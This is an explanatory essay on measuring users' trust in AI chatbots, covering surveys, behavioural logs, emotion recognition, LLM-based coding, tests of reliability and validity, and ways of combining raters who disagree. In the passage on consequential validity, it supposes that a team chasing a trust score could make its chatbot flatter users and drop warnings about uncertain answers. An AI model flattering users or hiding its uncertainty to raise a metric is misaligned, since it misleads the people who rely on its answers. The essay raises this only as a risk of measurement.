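Software can log what users do with advice at almost no cost and without interrupting them. Kohn and colleagues distinguish compliance, which means following a recommendation or responding to an alarm, from reliance in a narrow sense, which means leaving the system alone while it works. Raw acceptance rates exaggerate both, because some users would have made the same choice without the system. Researchers can avoid this by asking for the person's own answer first and counting only the cases where the two differ. For numerical advice, they often calculate a weight:

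weight of advice = (final answer − first answer) / (advice − first answer)

If a nurse first estimates that a patient needs 40 ml of a fluid, the system recommends 60 ml, and she settles on 55 ml, the weight is 15/20, or 0.75. It would be 0 if she ignored the advice and 1 if she adopted it fully. The drawbacks are that she has to make every decision twice, and that committing to 40 ml first may make her less willing to change her mind.

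Behaviour also has causes other than trust. Kohn and colleagues note that busy people may accept advice because they have no time to question it, and that people rely more on themselves when the risk is high. Reaction times are especially easy to misread. Accepting a recommendation quickly suggests trust, but so does responding slowly to an alarm, since the person may have stopped paying attention, though the evidence on alarms is mixed.

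If trust is defined as acting without checking, the obvious behaviour to record is checking. In the laboratory, researchers sometimes make participants wait 30 seconds for each check, because people have little reason not to check when it takes no time or effort. The developer has no such control in ordinary use, where a user with little else to do may check just to pass the time. Chatbot logs also omit checks made elsewhere, such as a phone call to a pharmacist.

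Return visits are just as easy to record, but they indicate trust only where people are free to go elsewhere. It may also be unclear whom the visitor trusts. In *Asymmetric Trust Effects of Corrective AI in Expert Advisory Workflows*, Kim, Daneshi and colleagues (2026) had 157 people plan a course schedule with a simulated human adviser, who in some versions had help from an AI assistant. Everyone ended up with a valid schedule, but participants whose adviser had made a mistake along the way said they were less likely to use that adviser again. They did not trust the AI more for helping to correct the mistake. Kim and colleagues could see this because they asked separately about the adviser, the assistant and the team, which a clinic could not tell apart by counting returning patients.

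### Asking during use or afterwards

Kohn and colleagues describe a trade-off in when to survey people about their trust. A survey during a task interrupts it, which can change how people work and worsen their performance, while a survey afterwards depends on memory. To keep interruptions short, some researchers ask a single question dozens of times, or ask only whether trust has gone up, gone down or stayed the same. They can then plot trust over time and compare it with the system's reliability at each point.

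Suppose two people rate their trust in a chatbot after each of six answers:

| | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 6 | 6 | 6 | 6 | 2 | 3 | 4.8 |
| Ben | 2 | 3 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 3.8 |

Suppose Ana trusts a chatbot more than Ben does on average over a session, but Ben trusts it more at the end. If both then fill in a questionnaire according to how they feel at that point, Ben's score will be higher. Redelmeier and Kahneman found a similar effect for pain in 1996. Patients' later ratings of a painful medical procedure followed its worst moment and its last few minutes, and depended little on how long it lasted. Trust may not work the same way, but a developer should not assume that a final survey measures average trust over the session.

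The two methods also reach different people. Users who gave up halfway may never see the final survey, while people in a hurry dismiss questions that pop up during use. Asking about trust may itself make users more watchful. A service with many users can reduce the burden by asking each person only once, at a random moment. This gives a fair estimate of how average trust changes during a session, but it cannot track changes in one person's trust, such as Ana's.

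### Inferring emotion from faces, voices and text

Companies can try to infer affect without asking people how they feel. A typical system for faces detects movements such as a lowered brow, and a classifier turns them into a label such as "anger". The classifier was usually trained on labels from people who looked at pictures and named an emotion, so it predicts the emotion an observer would name, which may not be what the person in the picture felt.

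*Emotional Expressions Reconsidered* (Barrett, Adolphs and colleagues, 2019) reviewed more than 1,000 papers on whether facial expressions reveal emotions. The five reviewers, two of them computer scientists, came from different sides of the debate. They concluded that people scowl when angry and smile when happy more often than chance would predict, but not often enough to infer a feeling from a face alone. Angry people scowled in roughly 30% of cases. Expressions also vary between cultures, between situations and between people in the same situation, and one expression can accompany several emotions.

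Suppose a person scowls 30% of the time when she is angry, which is the figure from the review. Suppose also, using invented figures, that she is angry 10% of the time and scowls 10% of the time when she is not angry, for instance when concentrating. Out of 1,000 moments, she scowls in 30 of the 100 angry ones and in 90 of the other 900. A camera that detected every scowl and reported anger each time would be right in 30 cases out of 120, or 25%, so better cameras would not fix the problem.

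Researchers who study and model expression have replied that the review tested too simple a theory. *Mapping the Passions* (Cowen, Sauter and colleagues, 2019) argues that the debate has focused on six emotions and a fixed facial pose for each, whereas people distinguish dozens using the face, voice and body together. *Sixteen facial expressions occur in similar contexts worldwide* (Cowen, Keltner and colleagues, 2021) used machine learning to analyse 6 million videos from 144 countries. It found that particular expressions tended to appear in particular settings, such as weddings or sporting events, and that about 70% of these associations held across 12 world regions. Another reply, from affective computing, the branch of computer science concerned with emotion, is to combine several signals and compare each person with their own usual behaviour.

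These replies make it harder to dismiss expressions as noise. They give weaker support for scoring one user's emotion at one moment, because the videos link expressions to events and contain no record of what anyone felt. Extra signals may well improve predictions, but developers can check this only by comparing the predictions with what people say they feel, so they still need a survey.

Voice systems use features such as pitch, loudness and speed, which tend to indicate arousal better than whether the feeling is pleasant. Text systems used to count words. In a much-criticised experiment on 689,003 Facebook users, published in 2014, Kramer, Guillory and Hancock counted a post as positive if it contained at least one word from a list of positive words, so "I am not happy" would have counted as positive. Language models handle negation far better, but even a perfect reading of a post reveals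 only what the writer chose to show other people.

Since February 2025, the EU's AI Act has also banned AI systems that infer people's emotions in workplaces and educational institutions, except for medical or safety reasons. Its preamble cites concerns about limited reliability, lack of specificity and limited generalizability, the same three shortcomings that Barrett and colleagues identified. It also cites the imbalance of power at work and in education.

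The ban does not cover detecting pain or fatigue, which the Act does not count as emotions, so a system may warn that a driver is tired. Software may also detect a smile, provided it does not infer happiness from it. The European Commission's non-binding guidelines limit the ban to inferences from biometric data such as faces, voices and typing rhythm, which leaves out analysis of what somebody writes. They would allow a call centre to track anger in its customers' voices, but not in its staff's. Under the guidelines, the medical and safety exceptions are narrow and do not cover general monitoring of stress at work. Outside workplaces and education, the Act generally treats emotion recognition as high-risk and requires those who use it to tell the people concerned.

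### Human coders and language models

A developer who wants to measure the warmth of a chatbot's replies, rather than its users' feelings, can have people read the replies and sort them into categories. Social scientists call this coding. They write a guide that defines each category, gives examples and says what to do with borderline cases. Two or more people then code the same sample separately, compare their answers, and revise the guide where they disagreed because it lacked a rule.

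The revision can take a long time. One data scientist interviewed for *Measurement as Bricolage* (Guerdan, Saxena and colleagues, 2025) worked with vets to define animal diseases in clinical records. The vets could recognize diabetes in a dog but struggled to state rules for it. The team looked for misclassified animals, added a rule, such as one about white blood cells, and tried again, 20 to 30 times. Another interviewee printed out student essays and asked former teachers to explain why each had received its grade. A guide for warmth would need similar work, for example to decide whether a gentle refusal is warm.

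Coding assumes that the quality is visible in the material, but a stranger may mistake an insult between old friends for hostility. Coders also get tired, apply the rules differently over time, and may share a background that the users do not. Above all, they are too slow to score every reply or post.

Many researchers now put the coding guide into a prompt and have a language model apply it, as Jia and colleagues did with a survey scale of anti-democratic attitudes. *ChatGPT outperforms crowd workers for text-annotation tasks* (Gilardi, Alizadeh and Kubli, 2023) compared ChatGPT with online workers who were given the same instructions for labelling tweets and news articles. On average, ChatGPT's agreement with trained human coders was about 25 percentage points higher than the workers', and each label cost less than $0.003, roughly a thirtieth of what the workers cost. The tasks included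 judging an article's topic and relevance, which people disagree about less than they do about warmth. OpenAI has since applied the method to affect, using automated classifiers to look for emotional cues in more than 3 million conversations (Phang and colleagues, 2025, *Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT*).

Language models make different errors from human coders. *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (Zheng et al., 2023) found that models comparing two replies can favour whichever comes first, and can prefer longer replies. Running each comparison in both orders helps with the first bias. Small decisions about the model and prompt can also affect the results. *Large Language Model Hacking* (Baumann et al., 2025) used 18 models to repeat 37 labelling tasks from published social science. Even with the best models, the labels led to a wrong conclusion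 for about one hypothesis in three.

A team that uses a model as a coder needs to compare the model's output with a sample coded by people, and to repeat the comparison whenever the team changes the prompt or the provider replaces the model. Newer models may make fewer mistakes, but greater accuracy does not settle how to define a contested quality. Where the coding guide is vague, human coders tend to disagree, which alerts the team that it still has to decide what the guide means. A single model may interpret the vague part the same way every time, which makes the results look settled even though the team has not decided.

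### How teams choose in practice

Textbook measurement starts with a concept and then collects data to suit it. Guerdan and colleagues studied what happens when the data already exist. In late 2023 they interviewed 15 data scientists, eight in education and seven in healthcare, about how they chose a target variable, the quantity a model learns to predict. The interviewees had worked with concepts such as "engagement", "work ethic" and "clinical relevance", which are as hard to define as trust.

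They weighed five criteria. Validity is whether the variable captures the concept. Predictive performance is how accurately a model can predict the variable. Simplicity is how easy the variable is to explain and maintain, resource requirements are how much money and work it requires from the organization, and portability is whether it will work in another school, hospital or country.

In practice, interviewees compromised on validity to meet other criteria. One, at a large education company, considered a more valid way of scoring essays that combined several outcomes, but the team dropped it because it made the software unreliable. Another had a statistical model of student engagement that drew on several kinds of data. Engineers and product managers distrusted the model when it showed that their new features had not helped, so the data scientist instead used single outcomes, which those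 colleagues regarded as "hard data". A third, who was predicting complications of diabetes, switched from heart problems to kidney function, partly because heart problems were hard to predict.

Several interviewees were much stricter about predictive performance. One would not continue with a project unless the model scored at least 0.7 on a standard measure, the probability that it ranks a randomly chosen positive case above a randomly chosen negative one. Guessing would score 0.5. Guerdan and colleagues suggest that people can enforce such a cut-off because performance is a single number, whereas judging validity means weighing several kinds of evidence. A team measuring trust would be similarly tempted to favor acceptance clicks over questionnaire answers, since clicks are plentiful and probably easier to predict.

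The interviewees did care about the quality of their measures. Some accepted weak ones only because little was at stake, and said they would be stricter about university admissions or clinical use. One abandoned a model for detecting coeliac disease, although it predicted test results well, because doctors had tested only patients who already looked ill.

Guerdan and colleagues also describe five ways in which the data scientists adjusted their targets: borrowing one from an earlier project, combining several outcomes, swapping one outcome for another, refining a definition, and using an easier-to-collect measure after checking it against a better one. Borrowing went wrong for the essay-scoring team. They adopted the field's standard measure of accuracy, but their model almost never gave the top mark, and some students submitted 30 to 60 attempts trying to get it. Checking one measure against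 another worked well for a mathematics platform's team. They had reading-test scores from only a few schools, so they trained a model to estimate reading ability from pupils' first lesson and compared its estimates with those scores.

The interviewees came from the researchers' own professional networks and described their own work, so the study cannot show how common these habits are. Guerdan and colleagues would keep improvisation rather than replace it with planning, because teams rarely have the money to collect ideal data, and they propose tools to help people see what they give up with each compromise. The mathematics platform's method would also suit trust. A developer could give the 12-item scale to a small random sample of users and check how well any cheaper measure predicts their answers.

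| Purpose | Suitable instrument | Main risk |
|---|---|---|
| Compare users' attitudes to two versions of a chatbot | 12-item scale after use, with trust and distrust scored separately | The last few minutes may dominate the answers |
| See whether a friendlier tone changes more than feelings | 27 adjective pairs, with two averages | People's answers to the two parts overlap |
| Follow trust through a session | Three-item scale or a single question, at random moments | Interruptions change the task |
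| Find out whether users accept the right answers | Log of first and final decisions, plus a review of which answers were correct | Workload or workplace rules may explain acceptance |
| Measure willingness to take a risk on another party | Trust game | Generosity and caution affect the amount sent |
| Learn how users feel | Ask them | Some will not answer |
| Study facial expressions themselves | Camera, with consent and within the law | Somebody reports a smile as happiness |
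| Score every post or reply for warmth or hostility | Language model with a coding guide, checked against human coders | The model hides gaps in the guide |

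## Testing whether the instrument measures the quality

An instrument's scores need to be tested for reliability and validity. Reliability is how closely repeated or independent measurements agree, and validity is how well the instrument measures what its makers claim it measures. Reliability comes first because it is easier to check and because an unreliable score cannot agree closely with anything else.

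### Agreement between measurements

The simplest check is to measure the same thing twice. Jacobs and Wallach describe an experienced New York teacher whom a statistical model scored at 6 out of 100 for effectiveness one year and 96 the next. His teaching is very unlikely to have changed that much. Repeating the measurement works less well for trust in a chatbot, because one bad answer can change a user's trust within days. Researchers therefore often compare the parts of a single measurement, or several people's judgements of the same material.

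For questionnaires, the usual statistic is Cronbach's alpha:

α = k/(k − 1) × (1 − sum of the items' variances / variance of the total score)

Here k is the number of items, and variance measures how much people's answers differ. If the items are uncorrelated, the variance of the total equals the sum of the items' variances, and alpha is 0. If people who answer high on one item also answer high on the others, their totals vary more and alpha approaches 1. Suppose each of three items has a variance of 2, and each pair has a correlation of 0.6. The items' variances add up to 6 and the total has a variance of 13.2, so alpha is 1.5 × (1 − 6/13.2), or about 0.82.

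Alpha also rises with the number of items. Twelve items that correlate with each other at only 0.3 have an alpha of 0.84, slightly higher than that of the three items with correlations of 0.6. A high alpha on a long questionnaire is therefore weak evidence that all its items measure one quality. Asking the same question several times in different words also raises alpha.

When people code text, researchers often use Krippendorff's alpha, which compares the coders' disagreement with the amount that chance would produce:

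α = 1 − observed disagreement / disagreement expected by chance

Suppose two coders label 100 chatbot replies as warm or cold. Each calls 90 of them warm, and they disagree about 12. They agree on 88%, but much of that agreement could be chance. Nearly all the labels are "warm", so two labels drawn at random from the 200 would differ only 18.1% of the time. Krippendorff's alpha is therefore 1 − 12/18.1, or about 0.34. For numerical ratings, alpha can count large disagreements more heavily than small ones. A low value may mean that the coders were careless, that the coding guide was vague, or that the coders have different ideas of warmth.

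### What noise does to a correlation

Random error makes two quantities look less closely related than they are. If the errors in the two measures are independent of each other and of the quantities themselves, then:

observed correlation = true correlation × √(reliability of x × reliability of y)

Suppose users' trust in a chatbot has a true correlation of 0.6 with how often they follow its advice. A developer measures trust with a single survey question, which has a reliability of 0.5, and advice-taking from usage logs, with a reliability of 0.8. The developer will observe a correlation of 0.6 × √(0.5 × 0.8), or about 0.38. Trust will then seem to account for 14% of the variation in advice-taking, when it really accounts for 36%. With these measures, even a perfect correlation would appear as about 0.63.

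Researchers can correct a correlation for noise to avoid rejecting a good measure because they compared it with a noisy one. One large platform reported a correlation of about 0.2 between predicted and actual survey answers. If a single answer has a reliability of 0.5, the predictions' correlation with users' underlying opinions would be about 0.28, which is still weak. The correction fails when the two measures share errors. A user in a good mood may rate everything generously, and two sets of ratings will then correlate more strongly than the qualities they are meant to measure.

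High reliability does not make an instrument valid. Software that counts the words in a conversation returns the same number every time, but that number does not measure trust. The mistake is harder to notice when a developer asks users whether they enjoy talking to a chatbot, find it pleasant and would like to talk to it again, then labels the average "trust". Cronbach's alpha could easily exceed 0.9 for these questions, but a person may enjoy a chatbot's company and still look up every dose it recommends.

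### Seven kinds of evidence about validity

Jacobs and Wallach bring together seven kinds of evidence for validity from political science, education and psychology. They treat validity as a matter of degree that people have to argue for rather than check off a list.

Suppose a developer asks users of a medical chatbot to rate McGrath and colleagues' three statements after each conversation, then averages the ratings. The developer defines trust as willingness to act on the chatbot's medical answers without checking them elsewhere, and claims that the average score measures users' trust in the chatbot.

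Face validity concerns whether the results look plausible. If the highest trust scores came from users who had written in the comment box that they never believed the chatbot, that would count against the claim that the scores measure trust. Plausible results are only weak support, since plausibility depends on who is judging, but an implausible result is a good reason to stop and investigate.

An instrument has content validity if it covers the whole definition and nothing else. A doctor might object that none of the three statements mentions medical advice or checking. Content validity also depends on how the developer combines the ratings. Averaging lets a high rating for reliability make up for a low rating for trust, so it would be a poor choice if users refuse to act whenever either is low. Jacobs and Wallach also consider whether people dispute the concept itself as part of content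 validity. They think it is more practical to state which meaning an instrument uses than to wait until everyone agrees on one.

Convergent validity is agreement with other measures of the same quality that researchers have already tested. A correlation near zero with an established trust scale would count against the claim that an instrument measures trust, if both were reliable. Agreement with the 12-item Trust in Automation Scale would be weak evidence, because McGrath and colleagues took their three statements from it. Measures can also agree because they share a fault. Jacobs and Wallach give the example of COMPAS, which American courts use to score defendants' risk of reoffending. COMPAS counts a new arrest as a new offence. Its scores would probably agree with those of any other system that does the same, but all of them would miss crimes that led to no arrest.

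Agreement between different methods is more convincing, though less common. Verí reports a correlation of 0.58 between AICOS, a 2025 test for adults, and another knowledge test. Verí also found almost no relation between people's test scores and their ratings of their own AI knowledge. The two tests seem to measure much the same thing, while the self-ratings measure something different despite the similar name.

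A score has discriminant validity if it doesn't follow other qualities more closely than it should. The claim that a score measures trust would be doubtful if the score were almost interchangeable with a rating of how much users enjoyed the conversation. Ventura, Katzke and colleagues (2026) found a similar problem in *Exploring Trust Calibration in XAI*. They showed 418 people in the UK 15 predictions by an AI system that looks for skin cancer in images. Participants used sliders from 0 to 100 to rate their trust in each prediction, its trustworthiness and its likely accuracy. Each set of ratings was fairly reliable, at 0.78 to 0.82 on a statistic similar to Cronbach's alpha, but the correlations between the three sets ranged from 0.87 to 0.93.

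Some overlap is reasonable, since people should trust a diagnosis more if they think it is accurate. But with those reliabilities, even perfectly related ratings would have a correlation of only about 0.8 if their random errors were independent. The higher figures suggest that the ratings shared errors, as they would if people moved all three sliders to roughly the same place. Ventura and colleagues conclude that people may not reliably tell the three ideas apart without more guidance, a problem that a developer who asked only about trust would not discover.

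An instrument has predictive validity if its scores predict outcomes outside the instrument that should be related to the quality. If users whose trust scores average 6 out of 7 look up the chatbot's answers elsewhere as often as users who average 2, the score does not measure willingness to act without checking. The developer should also compare groups of users. Jacobs and Wallach describe a system that American hospitals used to choose patients for extra care, which predicted patients' future costs as a proxy for their needs. Black patients were sicker than white patients with similar predicted costs, because they had less access to care and so less had been spent on them in the past. Similarly, users who answer in their second language might behave differently from other users with the same trust score.

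A measure has hypothesis validity if its scores support what researchers already have good reason to believe about the quality. For example, trust should fall after a user sees the chatbot make an obvious and serious mistake, so a score that stayed the same would count against the claim that it measures trust. Jacobs and Wallach admit that hypothesis validity is not always clearly distinct from predictive validity.

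Consequential validity, an idea from the psychologist Samuel Messick, concerns what happens when people use the measure. Jacobs and Wallach report that when districts used test-based scores to judge teachers, schools manipulated their results and teachers taught to the test. A chatbot team that has to raise its trust score might remove warnings about uncertain answers, or make the chatbot flatter its users, who tend to trust flattering models more. Some testing specialists object that harmful consequences are a reason not to use a measure, not evidence that it is inaccurate. This objection is reasonable for a score that stays in a research paper, but it matters less once the score is part of an objective, because using the measure then changes the behaviour it is supposed to measure.

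Developers have to repeat these tests whenever they use a measure in a new setting because, as Wallach and colleagues point out, a measure that is valid enough in one setting may not be in another. There is no fixed threshold for sufficient evidence, but the evidence should be stronger when more is at stake.

### A survey question compared with behaviour

One of the best-known tests of a trust measure concerns a question that social scientists have asked for decades. People choose between saying that "most people can be trusted" and that "you can't be too careful", as reproduced in *Measuring Trust*. Researchers have used the answers to compare trust between countries and over time.

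*Measuring Trust* (Glaeser, Laibson and colleagues, 2000) compared survey answers with behaviour in two experiments on Harvard undergraduates. In one, pairs of students played a version of the trust game in which the sender started with $15 and the experimenters doubled the amount sent. The amount sent served as the measure of trust, and the share returned as the measure of trustworthiness. In the other, students stated how much they valued an envelope, addressed to themselves and containing $10, that the experimenters would drop in a public place. People who expect strangers to post such an envelope should value it more highly.

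The standard survey questions predicted trustworthy behaviour much better than trusting behaviour. Students who said that most people can be trusted tended to return more money, but their answers did not reliably predict how much they would risk. The 1999 working paper *What is Social Capital?* reports that some students were consistently more trusting than others but did not describe themselves that way in surveys. Questions about past trusting behaviour, such as lending things to friends, did predict trusting behaviour in the experiments.

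Noise is unlikely to be the whole explanation. A single question and a single decision in a game are both unreliable measures, which would weaken any correlation between them. But answers to the question still predicted how much students returned, possibly because people judge others by themselves, so honest people expect honesty. Generosity also affects the amount sent, so the game is an imperfect standard for judging the question.

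The experiments involved students at one university, and later work has not always found the same pattern. In 2003, Ernst Fehr and colleagues reported that some survey answers about trust predicted how much members of German households sent in a similar game. The student findings also concern trust in strangers, so they do not show that questions about trust in a particular chatbot fail. They do suggest asking users what they have done as well as whether they trust the chatbot. For instance, a survey could ask whether they acted on its last medical answer before checking it.

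### Trust and distrust in AI

Scharowski and colleagues were the first to thoroughly test the Trust in Automation Scale for AI. They wanted to know whether its 12 statements measure one quality, running from distrust to trust, or two separate ones. Jian, Bisantz and Drury had found correlations of about −0.95 between trust and distrust, and concluded that the two were opposite ends of one scale.

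The study collected usable data from 1,485 American residents recruited online. Each person watched two videos, one of a self-driving car and one of a chatbot, in which one system worked well and the other failed. The good car drove safely through a city, while the bad one approached a crossing without seeming to slow down for a pedestrian. The good chatbot answered simple questions correctly, while the bad one claimed that the sky is brown. After each video, participants filled in the scale, with "the AI" in place of "the system", along with questionnaires on their feelings and on their trust in that particular situation.

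As expected, participants trusted the systems that worked more than those that didn't. The good chatbot averaged 4.57 out of 7 for trust and 2.31 for distrust, while the bad one averaged 2.00 and 4.81. Both parts of the scale were reliable, with a Cronbach's alpha of 0.94 for the seven trust statements and 0.88 for the five distrust statements.

To test the structure of the scale, Scharowski and colleagues used confirmatory factor analysis. The researcher first specifies how many underlying qualities, or factors, are supposed to produce the answers. The method then works out what pattern of correlations between the items would follow, and compares it with the actual pattern. Three common measures of fit gave these results:

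| Measure of fit | Usual requirement | One factor | Two factors |
|---|---|---|---|
| RMSEA (error, allowing for the model's complexity) | Below 0.06 | 0.157 | 0.103 |
| SRMR (typical gap between actual and predicted correlations) | 0.08 or less | 0.085 | 0.051 |
| CFI (improvement on assuming unrelated items) | 0.95 or more | 0.887 | 0.952 |

The model with one factor failed all three requirements. The model with separate factors for trust and distrust met two but missed the RMSEA requirement by a wide margin. It is clearly the better model, but it does not fully describe the answers.

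Trust and distrust had a correlation of −0.70. Correcting for noise with the two alphas gives about −0.77, well short of −1. Part of that correlation comes from the study's design, because a failing system both lowers trust and raises distrust. Among people who watched the same video, the correlation was about −0.46, according to a rough calculation from the published averages and standard deviations. Within such a group, a person's level of trust in the system leaves a lot of uncertainty about their level of distrust.

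The wording of the statements could also explain the split into two factors, as Scharowski and colleagues acknowledge. All the trust statements are favourable and all the distrust statements are unfavourable, and people sometimes misread or skip over negative wording. Other researchers have found that this alone can split usability questionnaires into two factors. Scharowski and colleagues reply that theory supports a distinction between trust and distrust, and that the two scores relate differently to people's feelings. Positive feelings correlated at 0.41 with trust but only −0.17 with distrust, while negative feelings correlated at 0.46 with distrust and −0.32 with trust.

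Those differences are less decisive than they seem, because some people choose high numbers whatever the statement, which would strengthen the positive correlations and weaken the negative ones in the same way. A version of the scale with some unfavourable statements about trust and some favourable ones about distrust would help distinguish between the explanations.

The advice to report two scores is still sound, because anyone who later decides there is only one quality can combine them. The study also cannot show whether either score predicts what people do, because participants watched the systems without using them. Scharowski and colleagues suggest testing whether high distrust predicts reliance better than low trust does.

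### Measures built from text

Some researchers calculate social qualities directly from text instead of using questionnaires. They use embeddings, lists of numbers that a language model produces so that texts with similar meanings have similar lists. They then treat the distance between two lists as a measure of a quality such as novelty, creativity or bias. Li, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *The Proxy Presumption*, argue that researchers often name such a distance after a social quality without showing that it measures that quality.

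An embedding also reflects a text's topic, style and length. Even if a model kept the wanted quality separate from everything else, the ordinary squared distance between two texts would add the two together:

total distance² = distance² in the quality + distance² in everything else

Suppose a developer measures trust by how close users' messages are to a set of trusting sentences about medicine. One user's message differs from those sentences by 1 in attitude and 9 in topic, for a total of 10. Another user's message differs by 4 in attitude and 1 in topic, for a total of 5. The developer would conclude that the second user is more trusting, although the first user's message is closer in attitude.

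Real embeddings do not keep the parts separate, and Li, Yu and colleagues give a mathematical reason why training on text alone does not guarantee that they will. They assume that each text is produced by several independent hidden factors, such as attitude, topic and style, which all follow the same bell-shaped distribution. Rotating these factors mixes them into a different set that explains the texts equally well. Researchers therefore cannot tell from the texts alone which set contains attitude as a separate factor, and they need labels, experiments or further assumptions. The proof does not cover a classifier trained on human labels, though such a classifier can still learn to rely on topic or style.

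Li, Yu and colleagues then looked at 17 influential papers from 2020 to 2025 that propose measures of social qualities in text. Eleven provided full evidence of reliability, but only one provided full evidence of convergent validity and one of predictive validity. None provided full evidence of discriminant validity, although 11 offered partial evidence. These ratings involve judgement, and the paper reports no check of agreement between independent raters. The ratings also cover only evidence published in the 17 papers.

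A score can be reliable while its meaning remains uncertain. Li, Yu and colleagues built a measure of gratitude from the embeddings of short online comments that people had labelled for emotion. They made eight versions, for example by changing the embedding model or removing punctuation, and compared them on 2,000 comments. Agreement between individual versions was 0.85 on a scale where 1 is perfect, which researchers usually call good. But features representing the comments' topics could account for 78% of the variation in the score, while length and style accounted for only 2%.

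Li, Yu and colleagues treat the 78% as a warning that the score largely measures topic. The figure is hard to interpret because they calculated the topic features from the words in the comments, and people usually express gratitude with words like "thanks". Removing everything those words predict would remove much of the gratitude too. Adding the score to the topic and style features also improved predictions of the human labels, raising the chance of ranking a grateful comment above an ungrateful one from 96.6% to 98.3%. The score's errors are easier to understand than the 78%. For example, one comment with a high gratitude score sarcastically thanked somebody while calling them ungrateful.

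Li, Yu and colleagues argue that agreement with human labels is not enough, because people and software can make the same mistake. For example, a classifier may agree with human ratings of toxicity partly because the classifier and the raters both treat African American English as toxic. They also doubt that larger models will solve the problem, since a more accurate embedding preserves topic and style as well as the quality being measured.

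As a remedy, Li, Yu and colleagues propose having a language model rewrite each text to keep its topic but remove the quality, then subtracting the rewritten text's score from the original's. For trust, the model would turn "I took the dose it suggested straight away" into a neutral sentence about the same dose. They did not test this method in their example. It would work only if the rewriting changed nothing except the quality, which researchers would also have to check.

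### When two definitions pass

All these tests check an instrument against a definition. If the instrument passes, a developer can say that its score measures willingness to act on medical answers without checking, but not that trust should be defined this way. In the earlier example of a chatbot with two interfaces, accurate instruments for reliance and for calibrated trust would still rank the two versions in opposite orders.

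The dispute over COMPAS had the same form. Journalists found that the system wrongly labelled Black defendants high-risk more often than white defendants. Its maker, Northpointe, replied that Black and white defendants labelled high-risk were equally likely to reoffend. Researchers then proved that a system like COMPAS cannot satisfy both conditions when the two groups reoffend at different rates. Jacobs and Wallach count this among the disputes about values because each side could measure its own kind of fairness.

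The tests can still help people evaluate a definition. Wallach and colleagues apply the seven kinds of evidence to definitions as well as to instruments. Patients might point out that a definition of trust leaves out honesty, or a trial might show that pursuing trust as defined leads people to take the wrong dose. Such evidence can rule out a bad definition, but more than one reasonable definition may remain, and the people choosing between them may want different things from the chatbot.

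## Combining the judgements of people who disagree

Raters who share a definition and a coding guide still disagree about particular cases. Suppose three people call a chatbot's reply warm and two call it cold. Developers usually pool such answers, recording the reply as warm or as 60% warm. This is reasonable if the two dissenters misread the reply, because random mistakes tend to cancel out over many ratings. But if they have a different idea of how a warm person talks, the pooled label hides a difference in values.

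### Telling mistakes from real differences

One way to tell mistakes from real differences of opinion is to ask the same people again. Someone who misread a reply will probably not misread it the same way weeks later, whereas someone with a different view will give the same answer. *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens* (2026) had people rate the similarity of pairs of AI responses on a five-point scale. Agreement between raters was weak, with a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.33 for similarity of meaning and 0.37 for overall similarity. But when raters saw some pairs again after a long delay, in reverse order, no rating changed by more than one point. Carelessness is therefore unlikely to explain most of the disagreement.

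Rescoring can also show that much of a disagreement is not a lasting difference of opinion, as it did in *Creation of the Estonian Subjectivity Dataset* (2025). Annotators scored how subjective texts were, and their first scores were only weakly correlated. When two of them scored 250 of the texts again, their new scores had a correlation of 0.68 with each other, which was higher than either annotator's correlation with their own earlier scores (0.58 and 0.42).

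The interval between the two ratings matters, because a tired rater who repeats a harsh judgement ten minutes later may do so only because they are still tired. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026) separates a rater's lasting perspective from variation that arises during the rating work (RLHF is reinforcement learning from human feedback). Researchers can also ask raters to review their own work. In *VariErr NLI* (2024), people judged how one sentence bears on the truth of another and explained each label. Agreement (alpha) rose from 0.35 to 0.50 after they checked their own labels, and to 0.69 after they checked each other's. The rise to 0.50 is better evidence that some labels were errors, since a colleague who rejects a label may simply hold another view.

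Few researchers run such tests. *Data Annotation as Measurement* (2026) cites a count in which 56 of more than 80,000 papers on language processing reported whether annotators gave the same answers when asked again.

Another test is whether the disagreement follows group lines. *GRASP* (2023) compares how closely members of a group agree with one another and with outsiders. Researchers then randomly shuffle the group labels many times. If the shuffled data often show an equally strong pattern, the original could easily be due to chance. The groups need not be demographic. *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback* (2026) traces disagreement among mental-health experts to their professional frameworks. A stable split between groups may also come from different knowledge or different readings of the instructions, so it is worth asking raters for their reasons before calling it a conflict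 of values.

Both tests need more data than developers usually collect. *Majority Vote Silences Minority Values* (2026) studied social media posts, each labelled by three people. Its results suggest that training on the majority label makes a model overconfident about posts on the border between hateful and merely offensive. But with only three labels per post, a two-to-one split could mean that one person has a different threshold for hate or misread the post.

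How developers treat inconsistent raters can change the results considerably. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) argue in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* that some answers express no opinion, because people will answer questions they have never thought about. In two datasets of human feedback, removing the most inconsistent raters reversed the majority's verdict on harmfulness for 18.6% of prompts. The inconsistency leaned in one direction, so averaging would not have cancelled it out. Developers who remove such raters should still check who they are, because they may be removing most of a group that found the questions badly worded.

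### Two posts and four rules

Once the errors are removed, someone has to decide how to combine the judgements that still differ. Suppose there are 100 raters, 70 from group A and 30 from group B. Post X gets approval from 90% of A and 10% of B, while post Y gets approval from 60% of each group. X gets 63 + 3 = 66 approvals and Y gets 42 + 18 = 60, so a majority vote on each post would accept both. Four other rules rank the posts as follows.

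| Rule | Post X | Post Y | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean of all raters | 0.66 | 0.60 | X |
| Mean of the two groups' approval rates | 0.50 | 0.60 | Y |
| Geometric mean of the two rates | 0.30 | 0.60 | Y |
| Lower of the two rates | 0.10 | 0.60 | Y |

The geometric mean is the square root of the two rates multiplied together, so X scores √(0.9 × 0.1) = 0.3.

The mean of all raters weights each person equally and lets enthusiasm in one group offset rejection in the other. Averaging the two groups' rates weights the groups equally, so each member of B counts more than twice as much as each member of A. The geometric mean also weights the groups equally, but it penalizes one-sided approval. A fall from 10% to 5% in one group lowers the score by the same proportion as a fall from 90% to 45%, and a post that nobody in B likes scores zero however popular it is in A.

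Under the last rule, only the less satisfied group matters. A third post approved by 95% of A and 45% of B would beat Y on the geometric mean (0.65 to 0.60) but lose to it on the lower approval rate (0.45 to 0.60).

The mean of all raters depends on whom the company recruited, though people often treat it as the neutral choice. X wins only if group A makes up more than 62.5% of the pool. With 60 raters from A and 40 from B, X would score 0.58 and lose. *Hidden Consensus* (2026) cites recent experiments in which the demographic mix of raters and the handling of disagreement both changed how the trained model behaved.

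### Composing a jury

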